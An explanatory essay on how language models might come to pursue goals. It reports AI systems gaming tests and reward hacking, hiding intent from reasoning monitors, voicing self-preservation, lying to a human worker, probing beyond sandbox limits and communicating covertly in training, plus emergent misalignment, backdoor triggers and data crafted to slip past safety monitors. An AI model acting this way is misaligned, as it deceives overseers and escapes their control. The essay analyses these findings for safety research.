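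A forecaster could favour a bank run for the sake of its score without any malice towards savers. Honest forecasts have a higher expected logarithmic score when the outcome is more certain. If an alarming forecast produced a run 60% of the time and a calm one produced a run only 1% of the time, the expected scores for honest forecasts would be −0.67 and −0.06, so the forecaster would do better by issuing the calm one. Whether pursuing a high score is harmful therefore depends on whether the more predictable outcome is the worse one.

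Economists worried about this long before language models existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast is still possible. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. There may be several such forecasts, and their theorem doesn't show how to choose between them.

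Machine learning researchers mostly ignored the problem until Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of performative prediction in 2020. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. Traffic forecasts are an everyday example, since drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicts will be clear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when predictions are performative, a system can predict well either by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means changing the world to fit the prediction.

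Suppose the newspaper in the bank example has been publishing a forecast of 0.20. If switching to 0.99 had no effect on the world, 0.99 would be a terrible forecast, with an expected score of −3.69. Publishing it does change the world, which raises the expected score by 3.63 to −0.06, so the whole advantage of 0.99 comes from steering.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence them. He also showed that such predictions are often undesirable, so accuracy alone is a poor goal.

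A forecaster that cares only about its score may not be honest. Most theory about scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper states this assumption explicitly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) drops the assumption and finds that proper scoring rules could then reward experts for manipulating the world.

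*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that the best-scoring forecast is usually not honest. In their bank example, the chance of a run changes smoothly with the forecast instead of jumping in a sudden panic, and only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% match the chance of a run they produce. With a logarithmic score, the best forecast is about 97%, which produces a run about 94% of the time. This exaggerated forecast scores better because it pushes savers further towards a near-certain outcome. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scores that keep the best forecast as close to honest as one likes, but these scores make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They proved that no proper score can do this for questions with three or more possible answers.

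### Which kinds of training reward influence

Training can reward a model for influencing events only if the score comes after the output has had its effects. Pretraining on old text doesn't meet this condition. But meeting it isn't enough, because some training methods make no use of the influence even when the score reflects it.

If the bank forecaster were trained with the small corrections that pretraining uses, it would end up with an honest forecast, but which one would depend on where it started. If it started by announcing a 0.30 chance of a run, savers would stay calm and a run would follow about one time in five, so the corrections would on average move the forecast towards 0.20. If it started at 0.60, runs would follow nearly every time and the corrections would move the forecast towards 0.99. This happens because each correction moves the forecast towards the outcome that occurred,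 without any comparison between a calm week and a panicked one.

Suppose a company trains a hundred forecasters for a hundred similar banks and keeps only the highest scorers. Those will be the ones that announced 0.99. Reinforcement learning can have the same result, because when a model tries various announcements, 0.99 will score highest and training will make it more likely. In a theoretical analysis, Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes leads, under suitable assumptions, to honest forecasts, whereas methods that credit a forecast with everything that followed it lead to the highest-scoring forecast.

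Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the difference with a deliberately simple experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A program had to predict two random numbers, each zero on average, so the intended answer was always zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would vary less at the next step and so be easier to predict. A program could therefore make its later task easier by giving a slightly worse answer now.

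Programs trained with ordinary gradient training did not learn to cheat. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several copies of the program side by side and at intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, the programs often cheated, although the measure of performance was the same. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer loop also changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it. Regularly moving the programs between different copies of the environment stopped the cheating in the simple test but did not work well in the news service.

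These were small programs in artificial settings, so the results are weak evidence of how often large models do anything similar. But they show that a developer can unintentionally introduce an incentive to influence the world without changing the loss. AI companies compare versions of their models and keep the better ones, which is a mild form of the outer loop. The model has something to influence if the companies compare versions by how satisfied people were after a month of conversations, but not if they use a fixed set of exam questions.

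### Machines that only answer questions

Safety researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an oracle. People consult an oracle to act on what it tells them, so its answers are bound to have effects, even though its designers hope that limiting it to answers will make it harmless.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model trained on past share prices and news, which investors ask to predict a price a year ahead. The model has information about how investors use its answers. If it looks for a forecast that will still be right after investors act on it, it may predict a fall, which starts a sell-off that makes the forecast true. Recognizing that the forecast is self-fulfilling doesn't help an individual investor much, because anyone who expects the others to sell is better off selling first, even if everybody would prefer that nobody sold.

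In the extreme case they describe, a system that sought the best possible predictive score would have a reason to make the world very stable and predictable, and "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". If people refused to act on forecasts that looked bad, the system would have a reason to look for predictable futures that only looked good. Pursuing accuracy would therefore give the system an instrumental reason to do harm, even if it had no hostility toward people.

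The argument is valid, but it applies only to a system that can greatly influence events through its answers and that chooses those answers as a means to a better score. Pretraining does not reward choosing answers this way. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not assume that models will generally try to maximise predictive accuracy, but they think it plausible that some would, and that this would be dangerous. There seems to be no documented case of a language model choosing a forecast because making it would cause it to come true. The bank run example requires much less, because any system that pursues its score and has many readers could cause one.

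One remedy is to restore the condition that makes pretraining safe in this respect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose that on a few random occasions a machine should hide the oracle's answer from everyone, wait to see what happens, and then score the answer. On all other occasions people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. Manipulating readers therefore cannot raise its score, because nobody reads the answers that are scored. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward and so the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies disappears.

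Rewarding an oracle only for forecasts that nobody sees makes the forecasts people do see less accurate, as Armstrong and O'Rourke found when they trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the figure forecast. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody had seen a forecast, the oracle learned to answer 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The oracle's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when people could see them.

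Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an oracle predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer describes the wrong world for anyone who reads it. He would rather let answers influence people and remove the oracle's freedom to choose between them. In his example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. By picking one, the oracle would make a decision about her future that she never asked it to make. Heitzig would have it report a set of probabilities instead, selected by a fixed rule, and he shows that such an answer always exists. The founder may find a set less useful than a single number, but it would not obscure how much depends on what she and her investors do next.

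### The objective and the mechanism

What training rewards differs from what a trained system does internally, and people on both sides confuse the two. Sceptics, for example, often say that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot reason, plan or pursue anything.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that describing an AI as merely a next-token predictor confuses levels of explanation. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Many neuroscientists think that the brain also learns by predicting its next sensations, but nobody concludes that humans merely predict sensations. Similarly, Alexander argues, next-token prediction is the process that shaped the model, and the model's internal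 processing may look like ordinary thinking.

His best evidence comes from a study in which researchers at Anthropic examined how a Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters it has used and compare that with the width of the line. They found that it represents these counts as positions on spiral-like curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Predicting the line break is a next-token task, and the model solves it by calculation rather than by looking up which token usually follows which.

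Training on prediction alone can favour a model that plans, so the fact that a model only predicts does not show that it cannot plan. A model that must predict the next move in the record of a grandmaster's game can get some way by counting common moves, but it will get further by working out what each move leads to. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example, in which the text is a physics professor's reply to a new question. To predict the reply reliably, a model would have to do the physics.

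But a model could work out a grandmaster's plan without having the goal of winning, just as a detective can reconstruct a burglar's plan without meaning to steal anything. Alexander successfully answers people who deny that AI systems really think, but his argument leaves open whether anything in the model steers towards an outcome in the world.

The comparison with evolution supports the sceptic. A fox that catches a rabbit eats and may have cubs, so selection favours whatever made it chase rabbits, including hunger. Evolution meets the condition in the bank example because selection happens after the behaviour has had its effects, but pretraining does not meet it. If animals have drives because acting on them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, there is less reason to expect drives in a system whose outputs never had consequences during training.

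The page on the book's website argues that training purely on prediction would probably still lead to steering. One reason it gives is that a good predictor must steer its own attention towards the parts of a problem that matter. That seems right, but steering attention is very different from steering the world. The other reason is that the best way to predict something is often to intervene, as a scientist does by running an experiment. But scientists can act first and check their predictions afterwards. A model in pretraining can do neither, so the example assumes feedback that pretraining lacks. The page makes a stronger point when it adds that developers no longer train models only to predict, since they also use reinforcement learning to reward them for getting results.

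Some sceptics make the stronger claim that pretraining would remove any private goal that happened to form. They are right about goals that make predictions on the training text worse, because those goals would raise the loss and training would correct them. But training would have no means of removing a goal that didn't affect those predictions. Such a goal wouldn't lower the loss either, so one needs some reason to think it would form at all. Hubinger and colleagues, who take the risk of hidden goals seriously, think that because the prediction objective is simple, a model that really only predicts is easier to obtain than most other kinds of AI one might want. Pretraining thus gives little reason to expect a hidden goal, though it can't guarantee that there is none. It does give a model a lot of practice at predicting people who have goals, and goals could also enter through the characters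 the model portrays.

### The bare model and the system around it

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, thinks much of the confusion comes from using "language model" for two different things. One is the bare model, which only predicts text and consists of a design and a large set of trained numbers. The other is the system that engineers build around it, such as a chatbot, a search tool or a robot.

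If somebody asks a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, it answers "Burundi". In Shanahan's account, other software has placed the question inside a kind of script for a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and the bare model has supplied a likely next line. The model has not looked anything up or decided to inform anyone. He argues that it doesn't believe the answer in the full sense, because it has no way to check its words against the world and correct them. He thinks a system that consults outside sources and revises its answers comes closer to belief, and one that can see and act comes closer still, though he is cautious about using words like "belief" even for these.

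Shanahan draws the distinction for belief and knowledge, but it also applies to goals in the behavioural sense. In the cold store, the bare model only continued a text made up of instructions, readings and error messages, while the system kept trying to lower the temperature after its first attempt failed. That persistence came from the model together with the owner's instructions, the thermometer and the loop that kept returning results, and no single call to the model contained all of it. So a sceptic can be right that the bare model only predicts text, even though the system that contains it pursues a goal by any practical test. Premise 2 describes the bare model, not the whole system that a business buys when it installs an agent.

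## Goals that come from imitating people

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for changing the world, but the people who wrote the training text were often trying to change something. They wanted to sell a car, win an argument, get a refund or repair a server. Predicting what such people write next often requires some understanding of their goals, and a model with that understanding can produce goal-directed text without having a goal of its own.

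*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a Claude base model, a model that has only had pretraining. It completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. To continue a story like this sensibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants, what Linda doesn't know and what sort of reference would serve him, but that is no reason to think the model itself wants the job.

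Suppose a model is continuing an engineer's log of her attempts to get a website working, and her first command has just failed. The most likely next line is another attempt, because engineers who need a site running usually try something else. If that fails too, the most likely next line is a third attempt. The engineer doesn't exist, but she keeps trying to get the website working as the obstacles change, which is all that a goal in the behavioural sense requires. If the log is only fiction, no real website is affected. In a harness, however, the next line is a tool call and the error messages come from a real server, so predicting a persistent engineer amounts to persistently repairing the site.

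### Simulators and characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published an influential essay, "Simulators", on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality. It describes a language model as a simulator that can run any number of characters, and warns against confusing the simulator with the characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses this idea to describe chatbots as playing roles. A chatbot starts by playing a helpful assistant, but as the conversation goes on, the user's words add to the script and can change the role.

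Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that keeps no private notes never picks an object and just gives replies that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. The researchers think characters work the same way. At any moment many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

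On this view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, and a user who provokes threats from a chatbot has not exposed its true self, because "it is role-play all the way down". In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to the training text, where nearly everyone who writes "I" has a life to lose. The text also includes science fiction, which has many machines that turn on people to protect themselves.

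They were writing mainly about base models, and warned that reinforcement learning might make the simulator harder to distinguish from its characters. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extend the account to finished products. In their view, the training that follows pretraining selects one character, the assistant, and refines its traits. They cite some odd behaviour as evidence. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blazer. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would reward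 that goal, so the stories are the likely source.

These are anecdotes chosen by people who favour the theory. The theory is also rather hard to refute, because when a model makes an error no human would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the theory's defenders can say that the model is portraying the character badly. But the paperclip example does show that half a sentence about a secret can be enough to bring out a character with an alarming aim. There is no reason to think that Claude had the goal of making paperclips before somebody wrote that half-sentence.

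### Whether anything lies behind the character

Even if the goals belong to characters, the model might also have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one end is the "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that people in AI safety draw wearing a smiling mask. The mask is the assistant, and the monster is the model, which has alien aims and plays the assistant only as long as that suits them. At the other end, the model is like an operating system on which the assistant runs. It has no aims, and any goals the product pursues are the assistant's.

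In between, they describe a "router", a simple mechanism that picks which character to portray. If a company trains a model to keep users talking, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The product would then pursue the user's attention even though none of its characters cared about it. Deception could arise in the same way. If a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to portray a liar, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the user is misled even though the character isn't lying.

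The evidence is mixed. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the request as if it were a line in a computer file. A base model does the same, so this counts against there being something behind the assistant with steady aims of its own. Another experiment is harder to explain as pure prediction. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue that message rather than reply as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each about half the time. Later training had evidently changed what the model predicted even when it was not speaking as the assistant.

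Marks and colleagues point out that the assistant's preferences may have leaked into other text, or the model may have acquired preferences more generally. They don't claim to know which. The operating-system view seems the better description of base models. It is less certain for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, because programs trained only with reinforcement learning have learned to play superb chess and Go without any human games to imitate, so their pursuit of a win can't have come from a human character.

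### Models trained on flawed code

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published an accidental discovery about how easily an assistant's character can change. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for simple code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples were about AI or hurting people.

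The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. When they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes replied that AIs are superior and should enslave humans, as Evans recounts in his talk *Emergent Misalignment*. Other answers praised Nazis or gave advice that would badly hurt anyone who followed it. On the eight main questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developers had tried to prevent, while the original GPT-4o gave practically none. The newer GPT-4.1 did substantially worse after the same training. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

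Their comparison models help to show what caused it:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code gave no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change.
- In another set of examples, the user asked for insecure code and gave a harmless reason, such as teaching a class. The model trained on these showed basically no misalignment, although the code had the same kinds of flaws.
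- A "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, behaved quite differently. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, so it had not just lost its safety training.

The second comparison is the most informative because it shows that the flawed code itself mattered less than what writing it implied about the writer. Someone who supplies a flaw on request is being helpful, unlike someone who slips one into a beginner's program.

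Evans and his colleagues got similar results with lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil, had it generate number sequences that included numbers such as 666 and 911, and fine-tuned a second model on the sequences with the instruction removed. The second model also gave hostile answers, but only when the questions were formatted like the training examples. Base models also became misaligned, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a friendly assistant turning into its opposite.

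The model mostly expressed hostile aims in words. The eight questions gave it no tools and no chance to keep pursuing an aim when something got in the way. Developers also wouldn't choose to fine-tune a commercial assistant on 6,000 programs with planted security flaws. The experiment still matters because the hostility went far beyond anything in the training examples. A similar spread can follow when models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning.

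### Explanations in terms of character

Evans's explanation is that a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write secretly flawed code, so each training step can raise the probability of such code by making the assistant slightly more malicious. The assistant would only need to become malicious when writing code, but the training set has no examples of good behaviour elsewhere to prevent the change from spreading.

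*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for such a change inside GPT-4o. The team first found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produced the same effect as training on code, again with 6,000 examples in each field. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

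The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns, called features, that people can try to interpret. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and tested the ones that had become more active. One had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm. Some reasoning models wrote in their working notes that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

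This is better evidence than the hostile answers alone, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for possible sources of such features. They took features from four openly available models, searched a million web documents for matching text, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Turning up single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well.

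*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evil character is too broad an explanation for emergent misalignment. The researchers used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning examples. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data. Models instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Misalignment also fell by about half on average when the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same.

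They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice by suppressing a pattern taken from a model trained on insecure code. The misalignment rate rose from about 4% to 15%, but it should have fallen if both models had adopted the same villainous persona.

Li and colleagues make a good case that fine-tuning doesn't replace the assistant with a single villain in every context. Their results fit better with a weaker version of the character theory, in which training makes several unpleasant characters more likely and the context helps determine which one appears. Evans had already noticed that models gave worse answers when a question looked like the training examples. Either way, fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour produced other kinds that nobody had asked for.

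Training data that looks harmless can also make a model misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write examples that would get past a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned. It succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play.

### Whether a role is a motive

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that playing a role doesn't give a model the character's motives, just as an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish throne. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues along these lines about a well-known test of GPT-4. The model hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that keep bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. The historian Yuval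 Noah Harari has told this story as proof that AI can manipulate people. He leaves out that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, and had given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. Many people with poor eyesight have complained online about these puzzles, so the excuse was a likely one for a model to write in that role.

That explanation of the lie is probably right. It means GPT-4 needn't have had a scheme of its own, but what it told the worker was still false and still useful for getting past the worker's suspicion. The same dispute comes up over tests in which models resort to blackmail.

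Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is among the best-known critics of the idea that AI systems will develop a drive to survive. But she told Quanta Magazine that if people let these systems loose with access to a bank account, "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects". Shanahan and colleagues made the same point in 2023. If a chatbot playing a swindler tricks someone into sending money to a real account, the victim still loses the money.

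Mitchell's concession concerns the central point of the objection. A bank carries out a transfer whether the request comes from greed or a good imitation of it, so a system with tools may be unsafe even if it only imitates having motives.

The comparison with an actor is also less reassuring than it seems, because an actor has wishes of his own. The man playing Macbeth doesn't want to hurt the man playing Duncan, and he would stop if somebody handed him a real dagger. If the role-play account is correct, a language model has no such person behind the part. Any restraint must come from the character, from other effects of training, or from checks in the harness. The character usually supplies a good deal of it, since developers work hard to make the character helpful and honest, and when an assistant portraying a kind character uses tools, its actions have the effects of kindness.

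### How stable a portrayed goal is

Whether a goal belongs to a role or to the model itself still affects how long the behaviour lasts and what will stop it. A role's goal should disappear when a new prompt sets up a different role, whereas a goal of the model's own would carry over from one prompt to the next and could in principle lead the model to resist attempts to remove it.

So far the behaviour looks more like a role, which the model plays inconsistently. The GPT-4o model trained on flawed code gave acceptable answers to the same questions about four times out of five. A model that inconsistent would have trouble carrying out a harmful plan that takes hundreds of steps. But an agent works from a growing record of what it has already done, and a model tends to stay in the role that fits that record. After a few harmful steps, another becomes more likely.

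Retraining can work quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been made misaligned by training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well. However, on a wider set of tests some bad behaviour remained above its original level, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, that general misalignment fitted the bad training examples better than a narrow version confined to the task and was less affected by disturbances, so training may tend to settle on it.

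Changing the prompt is a less reliable cure. Developers can apply the finding about requested insecure code by adding a training instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, a method known as inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the bad behaviour can survive under prompts that resemble the instruction. In their small models, adding clean examples to the training set could even bring out a hidden trait that the bad examples alone had not produced, because the contrast tied the trait to a particular cue. Evans and his colleagues had earlier created this kind of link, called a backdoor, on purpose. They trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain trigger appeared, and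 its hostile answers also appeared only with the trigger. If hostility vanishes when a tester changes the prompt, this shows that the prompt controls it, but the hostility may still return under another prompt.

If the goals do come from characters in the training text, developers can also respond by changing the text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data made the assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. Changing the text would do less about a goal that arose outside any character. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier reinforcement learning would give such goals more opportunity to form, although they had not noticed their theory becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded that kind of training.

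## How reinforcement learning rewards getting results

Companies now do much of the training of their leading models by having them carry out tasks. The objection leaves this out when it describes language models as systems trained to generate information rather than to act. After pretraining, a company connects the model to a computer through software called a harness, gives it a task, and scores what it achieves. OpenAI's training tasks have included completing a spreadsheet, rebuilding a software library and publishing a post on a social media site set up for the purpose. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this agentic reinforcement learning. In the older kind of reinforcement learning, the model wrote a single reply to a prompt, a person or a program scored it, and the episode ended.

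### The score and the update

An attempt at a task includes everything the model writes and everything its tools return, from the first instruction to the last step. If τ stands for one such attempt, training tries to maximise the expected score over all the attempts the model might make:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) × R(τ)

Here θ is the model's internal numbers, P(τ | θ) is the probability that a model with those numbers produces attempt τ, R(τ) is the attempt's score, and the sum runs over all possible attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, J is the success rate, as *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) points out. Zhang and colleagues give a more general version that adds up rewards from different steps and discounts the later ones. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its full value.

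No computer can list every possible attempt, so the training program samples some and adjusts θ by a rule called the policy gradient. The simplest version dates from 1992:

change in θ ∝ average of (R − b) × ∇ ln P(a | θ)

In this rule, a is everything the model itself wrote during an attempt, and ∇ ln P(a | θ) is the direction to move θ to make that text more likely. The baseline b is usually close to the average score on the task. The update makes an attempt more likely if it scores above b and less likely if it scores below.

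The pretraining update also raises the log probability of some tokens, but a human author wrote those tokens, and each counts equally regardless of its effects. In reinforcement learning the model writes the tokens, and their weight depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the cheese wholesaler's agent scored 1 whenever the store was below 5°C by morning. A new thermostat setting would help only if the compressor worked, and an email would help only if an engineer came, so the score would depend on the compressor and the engineer. Agentic reinforcement learning therefore scores an output after it has had its effects, which pretraining on old text does not do.

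In its simplest form, the rule gives every token in an attempt the same weight. It also doesn't represent what the owner meant, so if the agent cooled the store but also emailed the door code to a stranger, a score based only on temperature would make that email more likely too.

### A shortcut that passes more often

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task. In 100 of them, the model uses a forbidden shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, and 60 of these attempts pass. In the other 900, it works honestly, and 45 pass. Shortcuts therefore make up 10% of the attempts but 57% of the rewarded ones.

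The average score is 0.105. With that as the baseline, a pass has a weight of 0.895 and a fail −0.105. The weights sum to +49.5 for the shortcut attempts and −49.5 for the honest ones. The update therefore favours the shortcut, although nobody meant to reward it and most of the honest attempts failed only because the task was hard.

A simplified form of training shows how quickly the share of shortcuts can grow. Suppose that after each round the model learns to imitate its rewarded attempts, so that shortcuts make up the same share of the next 1,000 attempts as they did of the attempts that passed in the last round.

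| Round | Attempts by shortcut | Passes by shortcut | Honest passes | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 45 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 571 | 343 | 21 | 36% |
| 3 | 941 | 565 | 3 | 57% |

The odds that the model takes the shortcut multiply by twelve each round, because the shortcut passes twelve times as often as honest work. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the model was getting five times better at programming. Real training moves in smaller steps and mixes many tasks, but it also pushes the model toward shortcuts that pass more often than honest work.

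The obvious remedy is to monitor for shortcuts and penalise them. If each detected shortcut scored zero, the monitor would have to catch about 92% of the successful ones before honest work scored better. If each scored minus one, catching 46% would be enough. Either way, the monitor discourages only the shortcuts it can recognise, so the ones it misses become more common. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which optimising against a monitor of models' written reasoning taught them to hide their intent.

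Training can strengthen the shortcut only if the model sometimes tries it. The problem is worse if the task is impossible, because honest attempts never pass, so training rewards only cheating.

Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. The models could recognize that users did not want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked, so a better explanation of the task would not have been enough to prevent it. The score had rewarded results regardless of whether the models got them in the way users wanted.

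Khursheed and colleagues produced the effect under controlled conditions by using reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on programming tasks they knew allowed cheating. They then gave it tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, training raised the cheating rate from 3% to 38%.

The researchers also tested whether a good character would prevent this. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained some copies of the model on a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. This training had worked by several measures, yet the copies still learned to cheat on the programming tasks. Rewarding them for following the constitution during reinforcement learning did not reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the ordinary model on written tasks unlike the programming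 ones, so they had kept some of that character. But monitors caught a smaller share of their programming cheats than of the ordinary model's.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems. The copies with character training resisted for longer, but by the end they gave harmful answers about as often as the ordinary model. In 92% of those answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. They seem to have kept the rules mainly as something to explain away. This was a small model and the rewards were set up to oppose its character, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a commercial product would do the same. They are still evidence against relying on an assistant's character alone when the rewards conflict with it.

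### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

The best evidence from full-scale training is in the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI used other models to review the written reasoning and actions of the models involved during their training runs, and found that training had rewarded several kinds of misbehaviour.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden program, copied the program exactly and received a positive reward. Various kinds of cheating became more common over these training runs. Most of it was fairly mild and consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's past versions. OpenAI notes that an ingenious shortcut is often what a user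 wants, so it is hard to say exactly where cheating starts.

In another task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent explored the machine, found that it could give itself full control, and changed the time directly. OpenAI calls this kind of behavior out-of-bounds probing. It was most common when the expected tools were missing or broken. The model received a positive reward in cases like this, and the rate of probing rose over one of the training runs.

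OpenAI had not meant to set tasks that needed such methods. It tries to repair faulty tasks, but it trains models on so many that some faults always remain. As with the impossible task in the example above, an ordinary fault such as a missing file can teach a model to get around restrictions.

Agents also learned to communicate without being given a channel. Some left notes in shared storage, perhaps as reminders to themselves, and others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began to trade information. OpenAI thinks this behaviour carried over from other training, in which agents had an official tool for working together and did better when they used it. Over one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

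OpenAI identified particular attempts in which the model broke the rules and then scored well, and the policy gradient makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in such attempts. This is evidence that the rewards contributed to the rise in rule-breaking during training. The rise alone would not prove it, since a model that is becoming more capable will also find more things to exploit. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate findings that suggest its own training helped to produce the behaviour.

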